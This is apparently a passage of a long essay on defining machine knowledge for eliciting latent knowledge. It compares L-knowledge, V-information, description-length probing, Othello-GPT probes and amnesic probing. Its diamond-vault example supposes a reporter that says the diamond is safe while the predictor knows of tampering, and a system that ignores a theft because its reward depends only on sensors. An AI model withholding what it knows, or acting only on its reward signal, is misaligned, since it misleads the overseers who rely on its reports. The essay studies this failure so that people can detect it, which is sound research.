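The logarithm comes from the time it would take to find the program by search. Levin's method runs all programs side by side and gives shorter ones more time. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) describes a version that works in rounds, each twice as long as the one before. In a round of time t, a program of length l gets t × 2⁻ˡ steps. When t is 2²⁰, or about a million, a 10-bit program gets 1,024 steps and an 11-bit program gets 512, so programs that need exactly those numbers of steps finish in the same round. In both cases, the length plus the base-2 logarithm of the running time is 20. Adding one bit to a program doubles the time it takes to find, and so does doubling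 its running time, which is why each adds one to the sum.

Levin complexity is thus the logarithm of the time this search takes, excluding the time spent checking answers, as the short guide *Algorithmic Information Theory* points out. Searching in order of Levin complexity is the fastest way to solve any search problem, to within a constant factor, according to *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories* (2026), the current version of an older paper by Levin. The constant is so large that the plain method has little practical use.

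The vault's owners face another obstacle because the search stops when it finds a program whose answer passes a check, and they can't check the answers they care about. Demski acknowledges that a translation that takes little compute to run could still be intractable to find. So L-knowledge defines what it means for the predictor to know about the theft but doesn't provide a way to find out whether it does.

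### An example with a budget of 100

Suppose that L is 100 and that the predictor stores a plain record of whether the diamond is in the vault. A 40-bit program finds and reads the record in 1,024 (2¹⁰) steps. The program's length plus the base-2 logarithm of its running time is 40 + 10 = 50, which is within the limit of 100, so the diamond's location is L-known.

Suppose the predictor encrypts the record with a 128-bit key that appears nowhere in the trace. A program can contain the key, which makes it 128 bits longer, or it can try all 2¹²⁸ keys, which multiplies its running time by 2¹²⁸ and so adds 128 to the logarithm. Either way, the program's length plus the logarithm of its running time is about 178. Including part of the key and searching for the rest gives the same total, because each included bit makes the program one bit longer and halves the search.

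| How the program gets the answer | Length K | Steps T | K + log₂ T | Within the budget? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads a plain record | 40 | 2¹⁰ | 50 | Yes |
| Contains the whole key | 168 | 2¹⁰ | 178 | No |
| Tries every key | 40 | 2¹³⁸ | 178 | No |
| Contains half the key and searches for the rest | 104 | 2⁷⁴ | 178 | No |
| Finds the key in the trace | 60 | 2¹⁵ | 75 | Yes |

These figures leave out the few extra instructions for decryption and searching. They also depend on a searching program being able to identify the right key, for instance because every other key turns the record into gibberish. If the record were so short that every key gave a plausible result, searching could not identify the right one.

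In the last row, the program has 20 more bits of instructions, for finding the key and decrypting the record, and can run 32 times as long. The total is still well under 100 bits. So if the key is in the trace, the predictor knows where the diamond is, however strong the encryption. This seems right, because a predictor that uses an encrypted record in its own calculations has to decrypt it, and then the key or the decrypted record will be somewhere in the trace.

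### The case for the definition

Unlike Shannon information, L-knowledge accounts for how much work it takes to extract an answer. The raw video and the trace carry the same information about the diamond, but a program that starts from the video has to recognise diamonds, robbers and fake screens, while a program that starts from the trace can skip that work if the predictor has already done it. Similarly, it is much easier to sum the primes below 100,000 if you already have the sum of those below 99,000. How much work the trace saves is a natural measure of what the predictor has figured out. Comparing the two programs also reveals a gap in the definition. Because the trace includes the input, anything easy to compute from the input counts as known, even if the network ignores it. Any language model would L-know how many times the letter "e" occurs in its prompt.

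Under this definition, a system also does not automatically know every consequence of what it knows. A network that represents the rules of chess knows whether White can force a win only if some program within the budget can get the answer from its trace. The definition also makes knowledge a matter of degree, because each fact has a lowest budget at which it counts as known. This fits how people talk about their own knowledge. Most of us know that 2 × 4 is 8 and could work out that 26 × 37 is 962, but would not claim to know the factors of a 600-digit number, even though we could describe a procedure that would eventually find them.

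Demski's other argument is that L-knowledge helps explain when a system is to blame. A system might represent that a burglar has fooled every sensor and taken the diamond, yet do nothing because its reward depends only on the sensors. Demski calls this malign negligence. Accusing the system of negligence implies that it could have taken the theft into account, and L-knowledge defines "could". If the theft is L-known, a program that is easy to find and takes little compute can read it from the trace, and adding that program would produce a close variant of the system that raises the alarm. Otherwise, any such variant would take too much compute to run or be too hard to find, and the accusation seems unfair.

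For safety, a definition that counts too much as knowledge does little harm, because a reporter that revealed everything L-known would sometimes give correct answers that the predictor didn't know. A definition that counts too little is worse, and Demski is less sure that this one avoids that problem, since a system might know something that no program within the budget could read.

L-knowledge can count too little as knowledge because it requires a program never to be wrong when it claims to be able to decide X. A program that is right 95% of the time does not count at all. Demski mentions a relaxed version that would require only a set level of accuracy, such as 95%, but does not develop it. Applying the idea to real networks will require something like this version, because real probes make mistakes. However, if the diamond is in the vault in 95% of the situations, a program that always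 answers "yes" is 95% accurate without reading anything. The required accuracy therefore has to be well above what a program could achieve by ignoring the trace.

### Kirsh on explicit information

The idea that knowledge depends on how hard it is to access is older than language models. In 1990, the cognitive scientist David Kirsh asked when a system represents a piece of information explicitly. Writing information out in words is not enough to make it explicit. For example, "Police police police police police" is a grammatical English sentence meaning that police who are policed by other police also police police, but hardly anyone can understand it at a glance.

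Kirsh proposed measuring explicitness by how much computation a creature needs to extract the information. The numeral "5" represents the number five more explicitly than "the fifth root of 3,125" does, and "the seventeenth root of 762,939,453,125" is less explicit still. The measure depends on the creature, because someone who has memorised the powers of five can recall that last root immediately, while someone else would need a calculator.

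A network has L-knowledge of X if any program within the budget can read X from it, even if the network itself can't run that program. This makes L-knowledge easier to apply, because nobody has to find out first which operations come easily to the network. However, L-knowledge may include things that the network can't access.

Steiner (2005), in *Mental Explicitness*, quotes Kirsh's claim that explicitness concerns "how quickly information can be accessed", and objects that accounts based on access confuse what a system could access with what is present in it. Philosophers such as Andy Clark think information is explicit if it is easy to access and use. On their view, knowledge stored in the connections of a neural network is explicit if it is easy to call up, even while the network is doing something else. Kirsh seems to require a distinct physical structure as well. Steiner would call information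 explicit only while a distinct physical structure whose function is to carry it is active.

The same question arises for L-knowledge, and the answer depends on whether the execution trace includes the weights. If it does, a program might read a fact from the weights that the network did not retrieve on this occasion. If it doesn't, we have to say that a model stops knowing the capital of Poland whenever it answers a question about something else. Either choice is acceptable, depending on the claim. Leaving the weights out makes sense for the theft of the diamond, which concerns one scene, but they have to be included for standing facts such as the capital of Poland.

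### Algorithmic knowledge

Logicians encountered the domino problem decades before Demski did. In their standard model, an agent knows a claim if the claim is true in every situation compatible with the agent's present state. The agent therefore knows every logical truth and every logical consequence of what it knows, which is called the problem of logical omniscience.

Halpern, Moses and Vardi, in *Algorithmic Knowledge* (1994), point out that this does no harm when a designer merely describes a system in terms of knowledge. It matters when agents have to act on what they know, because then they have to compute it. So they split an agent's state into an algorithm A and some data ℓ. Given a claim φ and the data, the algorithm returns "Yes", "No" or "?". Then

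the agent algorithmically knows φ ⇔ A(φ, ℓ) = "Yes".

"No" means the agent does not know φ, which is different from knowing that φ is false. "?" means the agent can't work out whether it knows φ, so it serves much the same purpose as a first bit of 0 in Demski's definition.

Halpern and colleagues also faced the problem of programs that always give the same answer. Anyone can use an algorithm that always returns "Yes" or one that always returns "No", and on any question one of them is right. They reply that nobody "has" an algorithm in the relevant sense without knowing when to use it, and they make the algorithm part of the agent's state. An agent can still have a bad algorithm that returns "Yes" to falsehoods, in which case the definition describes belief. For knowledge, they require the algorithm to be sound, meaning that its definite answers are always correct. An algorithm that always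 returned "?" would be sound, though its owner would know nothing. Demski's requirement that the second bit be correct whenever the first is 1 is also a soundness requirement.

Their main example of computational difficulty is encryption. Two agents receive the same encrypted message, but only one has the secret key. The encrypted message determines the original text, so in the standard model both agents know that text. Only the agent with the key knows it algorithmically, because decrypting the message without the key would take a huge amount of computing power.

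The two definitions disagree about an unskilled card player. Suppose a novice and an expert at blackjack have seen the same cards. For Halpern and colleagues, only the expert knows whether to draw another, because the two players use different algorithms. Under L-knowledge, both players know, provided a short program could work out the right move from either player's record of the cards. Most people would say that the novice does not yet know how to play, though one could defend L-knowledge on the grounds that the novice would need only a few lines of instruction to play well.

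This is the main thing Demski gives up to make the definition general. Halpern and colleagues need to know which algorithm an agent uses, and they admit that there is often more than one way to divide a state into algorithm and data. A secret key, for instance, could belong to either. The division is even less clear for a neural network, because the same weights store facts and carry out the calculations. Demski's definition requires only a record of the computation.

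### How large should the budget be?

What the predictor counts as knowing now depends on L, and no value is obviously right. With L at 100, a 40-bit program can run for almost 2⁶⁰ steps, which would take about 36 years at a billion steps a second. Because only the logarithm of the running time counts towards the limit, running a program a million times longer adds only about 20 to the total. A limit that rules out breaking a 128-bit key therefore still allows a program to follow a very long row of dominoes to its end, and the predictor counts as knowing the result. The predictor is no longer logically omniscient, but it still counts as knowing far more than any real network works out on a single input.

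The length of a program also depends on the language it is written in. As *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity* (2024) explains, changing the language changes program lengths by up to a constant, such as the length of an interpreter between the two languages. Theorists can usually ignore this constant, but an interpreter for a real programming language is far longer than 100 bits. A language designed for the purpose could also have a single short command for "report whether the diamond is in the vault". A figure such as L = 100 is therefore meaningful only if we first fix a language that doesn't have the answers built in.

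No single value of the limit L admits ordinary linear probes and excludes the program that tries every 128-bit key. A linear probe on a layer with 4,096 activations needs 4,096 multipliers, which take up 32,768 bits at eight bits each and 4,096 bits even at one bit each. A limit of 100 therefore excludes these probes, though most researchers consider them about as simple as a decoder can be. Raising the limit to 33,000 would admit them, but it would also admit the key-searching program, which comes to only 178, and the encrypted book would then count as known.

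The problem comes from adding the length and time terms together, which the idea doesn't require. Any rule that penalizes both length and time would serve the same purpose, and separate limits would handle this case. For example, a limit of 100,000 bits and a billion steps admits the probe, which runs in a few thousand steps, and excludes the search for the key. But with separate limits, L-knowledge loses its neat connection with Levin's search.

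Another remedy is to replace the bit count with a chosen family of decoders, such as all linear probes, and measure how much information about X those decoders can extract. This measure is called V-information. *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity* describes it alongside Levin complexity as a related idea for deep networks.

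## Knowledge as information a limited decoder can use

Demski's definition rejects any program that makes a mistake, but every real probe makes some. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) instead consider decoders that output probabilities, and measure in bits how much better those decoders predict something when given the data. On this account, knowledge comes in degrees, and a model knows a fact only relative to a chosen family of decoders.

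### What V-information measures

Xu and colleagues score a decoder by its log loss, which is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the true answer. A decoder that gives "the diamond is there" a probability of 80% loses 0.32 bits if the diamond is there and 2.32 bits if it isn't. One that always says 50% loses exactly 1 bit each time. Let V be the family of allowed decoders, Y the fact, and X whatever the decoder sees, which here means a network's activations. Then

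H_V(Y | X) = the lowest average log loss that any decoder in V achieves when it sees X

H_V(Y | nothing) = the lowest average log loss that any decoder in V achieves when it sees nothing

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | nothing) − H_V(Y | X)

The last quantity is the V-information. If V contains every possible function, it equals Shannon information.

Because of the subtraction, the program that always answers "yes" gets no credit for being right in a vault where the diamond is present 95% of the time. A decoder without access to the activations can predict "95%" every time, for an average loss of 0.29 bits. A decoder that ignores the activations does no better, so it contributes no V-information, however accurate it looks. Xu and colleagues also require that, for any prediction a decoder in V can make, some decoder in V makes that prediction for every input. Linear probes meet this condition because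 their multipliers can all be zero. The requirement guarantees that V-information is never negative, since a decoder can always ignore its input.

V-information is an average over many cases, but the vault's owners care about one theft. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) uses a version for single cases, which compares the probability the best decoder assigns to the true answer with the probability it would assign without the input. The resulting number can be negative, because on some inputs the decoder would have done better to ignore the activations.

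### Why computation can create usable information

A network's activations never carry more Shannon information about the diamond than its input does, but they can carry more V-information. Xu and colleagues point out that decrypting a message similarly creates usable information for decoders that can process ordinary language.

In a network, for example, applying a decoder to layer 10 is the same as running layer 10 on the activations of layer 9 and then applying the decoder. If V contains every function, it already includes this combined procedure, so reading layer 10 has no advantage over reading layer 9. When V contains only linear decoders, it usually doesn't include the combined procedure, so layer 10 can make information available that no decoder in V could extract from layer 9. Processing can also reduce V-information, as encryption does.

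In the smallest example, two neurons, a and b, are independent fair bits, and Y is their exclusive-or, which is true when they differ. Together the neurons determine Y, so they carry 1 bit of Shannon information about it, but either neuron alone carries none.

| a | b | Y | max(0, a − b) | max(0, b − a) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | false | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | true | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | true | 1 | 0 |
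| 1 | 1 | false | 0 | 0 |

A linear decoder computes a score s = w₁a + w₂b + c and converts it into a probability, with positive scores favouring "true". The scores for the first and last rows add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2c, and so do the scores for the two middle rows. If a decoder got every row right, the first sum would be negative and the second positive, which is impossible because the two sums are equal.

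A linear decoder can still get three rows right. Suppose it gives the true answer a probability of 90% in each of the first three rows. The equal sums then force its score in the last row to be positive and three times as large as in the middle rows, so it gives the true answer there a probability of 1 in 730. The loss on that row is 9.5 bits, which brings the average loss to about 2.5 bits, far worse than the 1 bit from always assigning 50%. No choice of multipliers brings the average loss below 1 bit. The V-information for linear decoders is therefore 1 − 1 = 0 bits, even though one of them is right 75% of the time.

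A decoder with one hidden layer can first compute the two right-hand columns of the table. Their sum is 1 when Y is true and 0 when it is false, so a weighted sum of them can give the true answer a probability as close to 100% as we like. The V-information for this family of decoders is therefore 1 bit. If the network's own next layer computes those columns, a linear decoder reading that layer also gets 1 bit, though the Shannon information is 1 bit at both layers.

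### Training and testing a linear probe

To measure this in a real network, researchers collect labelled activations from one layer and one token, and set some examples aside. They fit a linear probe to the rest, using gradient descent to minimize its log loss. They then test it on the unseen examples, because a probe with 4,096 multipliers can usually fit 1,000 examples perfectly even if the labels are random. Subtracting the probe's log loss on the unseen examples from the log loss of the best constant guess gives an estimate of V-information for linear decoders.

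In practice, most researchers report accuracy or AUC, which is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen true case above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. V-information is much easier to estimate than Shannon information when the data are long lists of numbers. Xu and colleagues prove that, for simple families of decoders, the estimation error shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of examples, so halving the error takes about four times as many examples.

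Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, use V-information to define a model's knowledge of a fact at a given layer as the degree to which a linear decoder can predict the fact from that layer's activations. They asked a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, whether conclusions followed from premises, using arguments with 30 different logical structures. They trained each probe on 29 structures and tested it on the one left out, so a probe could not succeed by recognising a structure from its training data. They also chose the layer using only the training structures, because choosing the layer with the best test score would inflate the result. The probes reached an AUC of 0.96, although the model had answered "yes" to all 1,200 questions.

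### Why linear decoders became the standard

Probing began in neuroscience. Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Probing artificial neural networks*, describe a problem that neuroscientists call "decoding from the retina". A powerful enough decoder could identify objects from activity in the retina, even though the retina does not recognise objects. Many neuroscientists therefore used only linear decoders, reasoning that one brain region might plausibly take a weighted sum of another region's signals. Linear decoders also needed little data and computing power.

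*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) credits Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio with establishing the same tool for artificial networks. They found that in networks trained to recognise objects, linear probes could tell the objects apart better at deeper layers. In Xu and colleagues' terms, each layer created information that a linear decoder could use.

The argument from readout is stronger for language models than for brains. Each part of a layer starts by taking weighted sums of the activations, and the model's final scores for the tokens are weighted sums too. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) proves that whatever the network reads in this way must lie along directions that stay the same across contexts. The proof assumes that a linear step can read the feature, so it can't show that every feature is linear. Saurez, Lee and Har also trained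 a small network to do division in modular arithmetic, using a nonlinear output stage instead of the usual linear one. The network got about 95% of the answers right, while a linear probe on the same activations got about 20%. In some other runs, the network happened to arrange the numbers in a circle, and the linear probe succeeded too. So when nothing in the network has to read an answer linearly, the answer may not be in linear form.

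A linear probe can underestimate what the next layer can use. *Probing artificial neural networks* points out that the step from one layer to the next is nearly always nonlinear as a whole, even if it starts with a weighted sum. For example, one ordinary layer can compute exclusive-or, but no linear probe can.

Linear decoders can also be too powerful. In *Beyond linear regression*, Ivanova, Schrimpf and colleagues (2022) describe brain scans from which a linear decoder can recover the orientation of lines a person is looking at. The decoder may be using large-scale biases in the scan that are separate from the cells that process orientation and that no neuron could read. Ivanova and colleagues also object that nothing in the brain reads signals from the whole brain at once. This objection is weaker for language models, because the next layer receives all of a token's activations.

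Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, look for a principle for choosing the right family of decoders. Suppose two networks give every token the same score on every input. Lee and Kondor prove that, under mild conditions, a reversible linear change of coordinates, possibly with a constant shift, turns one network's final activations into the other's. It would be odd if a fact were readable in one network but not the other, so the family of decoders should be unaffected by such changes. To keep the family simple, they also require each decoder to be a weighted sum of functions from a fixed, finite set. The only families that satisfy both conditions are polynomials up to some chosen degree.

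Linear probes are the polynomials of degree 1. Degree 2 adds products of two activations, which is enough for exclusive-or, since (a − b)² is 1 exactly when a and b differ. On a task that required comparing two tokens, Lee and Kondor's degree-2 probes beat linear ones by 16.8 to 20 points of AUC. But the theorem doesn't determine which degree to choose. The class of decoders with one hidden layer of a fixed width also stays the same under any change of coordinates, and only the simplicity condition excludes it. The principle rules out some bad choices, such as decoders restricted to a few neurons, but it leaves much of the choice to the researcher.

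### Counting the bits in the probe and its errors

*Beyond linear regression* recommends measuring how complex a decoder is instead of drawing a line between linear and nonlinear. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, had already worked out a way to do this. Imagine that Alice and Bob both have a model's activations for a set of examples, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. She can send him a probe, followed by whatever he needs to correct its predictions. The cost is

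description length = bits for the probe + Σ −log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ),

where p(yᵢ | xᵢ) is the probability that the probe gives to the correct label of example i. The sum is the probe's total log loss. A short message means that a simple probe predicts the labels well.

Voita and Titov send the probe's multipliers with a code that uses fewer bits for those whose exact values hardly matter. Their other method avoids sending the probe. Alice sends a small block of labels, she and Bob both train the same probe on it, and she uses that probe to compress the next, larger block. They repeat this until Bob has all the labels. If the activations make the labels easy to learn, the probe predicts well early on and the later blocks take few bits.

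Voita and Titov tested both methods, accuracy and description length, on ELMo, a language model from 2018. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech and, as a control, a randomly assigned tag that the probe could only memorise. At ELMo's lowest layer, the probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%), but the random tags took 267,000 bits to send and the real ones only 163,000. Eight of the ten versions of the probe were no more accurate on the real task than on the control, but the description length was shorter for the real task in all ten.

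These figures also help answer the objection that a linear probe's thousands of multipliers would exceed any reasonable limit on program length. The probe in this experiment had two hidden layers and about 2 million multipliers, which would take about 16 million bits to store at eight bits each. The whole message for the real tags, including the probe and its errors, took about a hundredth as many bits.

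Description length and Demski's K + log₂ T both count the length of the decoder, but description length adds the bits needed to correct the decoder's errors, while Demski's measure adds the logarithm of its running time. The bits for errors accumulate with the number of examples, while Alice sends the probe only once. Suppose one probe takes 1,000 bits to send and 0.3 bits per label to correct, and another takes 10,000 bits to send and 0.1 bits per label to correct. For 10,000 labels, the simple probe gives the shorter total, at 4,000 bits against 11,000. For 100,000 labels, the complex one does, at 20,000 against 31,000. A description length therefore means little without the size of the dataset. K + log₂ T doesn't depend on any dataset, because the program must be right in every situation where it gives an answer.

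The measure can leave out running time when all the probes have the same small architecture, because they all take about the same small number of steps. But if Alice could send any program, one that tries every encryption key would count as simple because it is short, even though it would take very long to run.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, close this gap with a fixed time limit. Among all programs that finish within T steps, they pick the one that minimises the sum of program length and expected log loss. They call the program's length epiplexity and its expected log loss time-bounded entropy. When the task is to predict Y from X, epiplexity is the size of the best decoder and time-bounded entropy is that decoder's expected loss. They wanted to measure how much a dataset can teach a model, rather than what a model knows, but they faced the same problem.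 For example, AlphaZero learned to play superhuman chess and Go from the rules alone, by playing against itself. The rules and the training procedure are short, so by the older measures the trained network contains hardly any information.

| Measure | Length of the decoder | Running time | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-knowledge | Counted in bits | Counted as log₂ T | Not allowed |
| V-information | Limited by the choice of V | Limited by the choice of V | Average log loss |
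| Description length | Counted in bits | Not counted | Total log loss |
| Epiplexity and time-bounded entropy | Counted in bits | Fixed limit | Expected log loss |

A time limit excludes a program that tries every key, but not one that already contains the key. If the predictor encrypts its record of the diamond with the same 128-bit key every time, including the key makes the decoder 128 bits longer and can save almost 1 bit on every example. After a few hundred examples, the savings exceed the added length, so the record is readable by this measure, even though nobody without the key could find the program that reads it. Finzi and colleagues mention that one possible remedy is to count only the decoders that a given training method can reach. Voita and Titov's block-by-block code already works this way, since Bob has to learn the probe from the labels he has received.

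### The Othello board

Researchers' conclusions about a real network have depended on which family of decoders they chose. Othello is a board game in which players take turns placing black and white discs on 64 squares, flipping any of the opponent's discs that they trap in a line. For *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer network on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network received only lists of moves, such as "C5", without the board or the rules. In new games, its top choice for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time.

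To test whether the network represented the board, Li and colleagues trained probes on 80% of the data to classify each square as black, white or empty, and tested them on the rest. The best linear probe misclassified 20.4% of the squares, while a probe with one hidden layer misclassified only 1.7%. On an untrained network, both kinds of probe misclassified at least 25%. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board, but in a nonlinear form.

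Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, then spent a weekend with the same network. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda describes a neuron that responded to a white disc on D1 and a black one on E2 on odd-numbered moves, and to the reverse on even-numbered moves. The network predicts the moves of both players, and any legal move for black becomes a legal move for white if all the discs change colour. So Nanda relabelled the squares as "mine" or "theirs", from the point of view of whoever was about to move. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, give the results for the best layer:

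| Probe | Labels | Squares it got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 25.0% |
| One hidden layer | Black, white, empty | 1.3% |
| Linear | Mine, theirs, empty | 0.4% |

*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) also found that a linear probe could decode the board in these terms, even in a single-layer network.

This is the exclusive-or example on a larger scale. A disc is black if it is mine and black is about to move, or if it is theirs and white is about to move. Nanda suspects that the probe with a hidden layer combined two linear features, whose turn it was and whose disc it was. The linear probe for black and white did far better than chance, probably because it could recognise empty squares, which make up about 53% of the data. A decoder that identified every empty square and guessed the colour of the others at random would be right about 76% of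 the time, close to the linear probes' score.

Nanda and colleagues used the weights that Li and colleagues had trained, so the network was the same and only Y changed. For linear decoders, the activations contain nearly all the information about whose disc is on a square and much less about its colour. Yet it seems wrong to say that the network knows one and not the other, because anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate between them. Apart from the occasional pass, whose turn it is depends only on whether the number of moves so far is odd or even. L-knowledge handles this case better. A program that reads "mine" or "theirs" needs only a few more instructions to report the colour, so any budget that admits the first fact with a little to spare also admits the second.

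Relabelling can also go too far, because with complete freedom to choose the labels we could make almost anything linear, for example by defining Y as whatever a linear probe outputs. Nanda's labels are convincing because they follow from the symmetry of the game and are simple to state. Other cases are less clear. Nanda and colleagues imagine a network that calculates gravity and contains a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. The neuron represents distance nonlinearly, but it linearly represents distance squared, the quantity that appears in Newton's law. They conclude that what counts as a natural feature "may be in the eye of the beholder". But if we want the distance itself, we can treat the square root as part of the decoder and count the bits it adds. That number is small, and it doesn't depend on which quantity we consider more natural.

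## Knowledge as information the network acts on

A linear probe can read the Othello board from the network's activations, but this doesn't show that the network uses the board to choose a move. On the last of the four accounts, a model knows X only if it behaves differently depending on X and has a lower loss (the measure of error that training reduces) as a result. Paul Christiano proposed this view in reply to Demski's definition of L-knowledge.

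This requirement excludes Flint's rock and computer case, since neither uses the information it contains. A system can meet it without being aware of what it knows. The man who believes in water demons could count as knowing the chemistry of water, because his predictions depend on it.

### Seven criteria and a tampered camera

Christiano and colleagues spell the idea out in seven informal criteria, which pick out cases where it would be hard to deny that the system knows something. They use such cases to show that a way of training a reporter fails, because the reporter gives a wrong answer although the system knows a better one. For example, the robber steals the diamond and feeds the camera a perfect fake. When the owners ask whether the diamond is on the pedestal, the reporter answers "yes".

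The question has to be about something in the real world, and its meaning has to be clear, both here and in the training examples. A question about the diamond's location meets these conditions. A question about miasma, the bad air that people once blamed for disease, would not, because if the owners believed in miasma and the system knew about viruses, neither "yes" nor "no" would be clearly correct. The right and wrong answers also have to be far apart, as "yes" and "no" are. Two estimates of the diamond's weight might not be, since they could differ by less than the uncertainty in either.

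The thing in question must also have observable effects that people roughly understand. The owners know that a diamond on the pedestal normally appears on camera, but they don't have to understand everything else that affects the picture, such as the robber's equipment. The system must understand how people talk about diamonds. It should be able to predict what they would say about imaginary thefts, and should answer correctly wherever people can work out the truth, if doing so lowers its loss. Under these conditions, a wrong "yes" can't be due to misunderstanding the question.

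The remaining three criteria concern use. First, the diamond's location must matter to the system's task. It does if the robber's fake screen will tear an hour after the theft, because the camera will then show an empty pedestal if the diamond is gone and a diamond if it is still there. Second, some feature of the computation must reliably track the diamond's location, and this tracking must be what lowers the loss. For example, if one activation is high whenever the diamond is gone, holding it constant should make the predictor's forecasts of torn screens worse. Third, the feature must help on the input in question. For this theft, the predictor correctly forecasts an empty pedestal behind the torn screen, and that forecast would be wrong if the diamond were still there.

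This last criterion is hard to meet. If the screen never tears, the camera shows a diamond whether or not the real one is there, so information about the diamond's location doesn't improve the forecast. Information about the fake does improve it, because without the fake the camera would have shown an empty pedestal after the theft. In this case, the criteria give more support to the claim that the predictor knows about the tampering than to the claim that it knows where the diamond is, though either piece of knowledge would be enough to warn the owners.

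Christiano and colleagues do not regard the seven criteria as necessary for knowledge. They don't know how to test them in an arbitrary system, and they can imagine a case that meets all of them in which the system intuitively does not know. They do without a formal definition because every training method they had considered failed in cases where the system clearly knew the better answer, so they didn't need a definition to see that the methods failed. They expect borderline cases to become important only when the methods are much better. They don't expect a formal definition until someone has solved the problem, and they rely on human judgment until then.

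Demski answered that a solution might follow fairly easily from the right definition, and Christiano agreed that this was a good reason to look for one. A definition would also help anyone trying to prove that the problem has no solution because, as Christiano remarked, such arguments often involve cases where it isn't clear what the model knows.

Christiano thinks that clear cases of latent knowledge become more common as models become more capable. In his view, logistic regression has no latent knowledge, presumably because it computes nothing between its input and its answer that could go unreported. It works like a linear probe, but on the raw input instead of on activations. But he would say that a three-layer network has latent knowledge, even if it is purely linear, and that a two-layer network does too if it solves many related problems. It is hard to say what such small networks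 know, whereas a very capable model definitely knows many things, so it is easier to notice when a reporter leaves one out.

### Information that a network carries but does not use

If only information a network uses counts as knowledge, a successful probe is good evidence of knowledge only if networks rarely carry information they don't use. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. They made tense useless for this task by selecting, from about 393,000 pairs of sentences, some 70,000 in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Tense never varied, so it couldn't help a network tell these pairs apart.

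They trained one network on the past-tense pairs and another on an equal number of pairs with mixed tenses. They then trained probes to tell from each network's activations whether a new sentence was in the past or present tense. The probes met different verbs in training and testing, so they couldn't succeed by memorising verbs. Ravichander and colleagues did the same for whether the subject of a sentence was singular or plural, and for its object. These are the results for one of their four network designs, where guessing would give 50%:

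| What the probe looked for | Probe accuracy when it varied in the network's training | Probe accuracy when it never varied |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Singular or plural subject | 79.5% | 78.8% |
| Singular or plural object | 76.1% | 75.5% |

With the other designs, the two figures never differed by more than three points. Much of the information came from lists of numbers for individual words, learned in earlier training on other text. When the networks had to learn these lists from scratch, accuracy for tense fell to about 63%, but it was still almost the same in both networks.

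The software that chose the past-tense pairs agreed with the standard labels only 89% of the time, so some present-tense sentences probably got in. A second experiment avoids this problem. The network had to decide whether two strings of the letters a and b began with the same letter. Ravichander and colleagues inserted the letter c at random into half the strings, which did not affect the answer. A probe could still detect the c far more often than chance. It did less well on smaller networks, which suggests that networks keep such information partly because they have spare capacity. These networks were smaller and of an older design than today's language models, but the results show that training doesn't remove all the information a network has no use for.

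### Deleting information and watching what changes

Instead of making information useless in advance, researchers can delete it from a trained network. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT, which predicts words from their context. They took the activations for each word just before BERT's output stage and trained a linear probe to read, for example, the word's part of speech. In the simplest case, the probe's multipliers form a single direction w, which we can scale to length 1. They then replaced the activations h with

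h′ = h − (w·h)w,

where w·h is the weighted sum that the probe computes. Since w·h′ is 0 for every word, the probe can no longer tell words apart. A new probe might still find the part of speech along another direction, so they trained one and deleted its direction too. They continued until no linear probe could do more than one point better than always guessing the most common label. BERT's output stage then had to predict the word from what was left.

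Deleting anything from a network may harm it, so Elazar and colleagues also deleted the same number of random directions for comparison. Before any deletion, BERT predicted 94% of words correctly, which was easy because each word was in its input.

| Property | Probe accuracy before deletion | Most common label | Words right after deleting the property | Words right after random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
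| Part of speech, 12 types | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name, such as a person or place | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Whether a phrase starts here | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Whether a phrase ends here | 83.1% | 58.5% | 94.3% | 93.9% |
| Grammatical relation to other words | 76.0% | 11.4% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

Probes could read the boundaries of phrases well, but BERT did slightly better after this information was deleted. Deleting part-of-speech information, however, lowered BERT's score by 32 points, while random deletion lowered it by fewer than five. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy did not correlate significantly with how much BERT relied on the property, though six is a small number for such a comparison.

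Elazar and colleagues also conclude that BERT relies on grammatical relations, but their evidence is weaker. They had to delete 738 of BERT's 768 directions to remove these relations, and deleting 738 random directions harmed its predictions almost as much. When they hid the word BERT had to predict, as in its original training, accuracy was 4.67% after either deletion. The evidence for part of speech is stronger in this setting. Deleting it reduced accuracy on conjunctions from 78% to 4%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. In some sentences, BERT replaced "and" with "rotate" and "of" with "say", as one would expect if it had lost information about parts of speech.

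The method can also miss information that a network uses. It deletes only what a linear probe can find, and later layers sometimes recovered the part of speech after Elazar and colleagues had deleted it from an earlier one. The result can also depend on the layer tested. Deleting phrase boundaries from BERT's last layer made no difference, but deleting them from a middle layer reduced accuracy when the word was hidden. BERT may therefore have stopped using them by the last layer.

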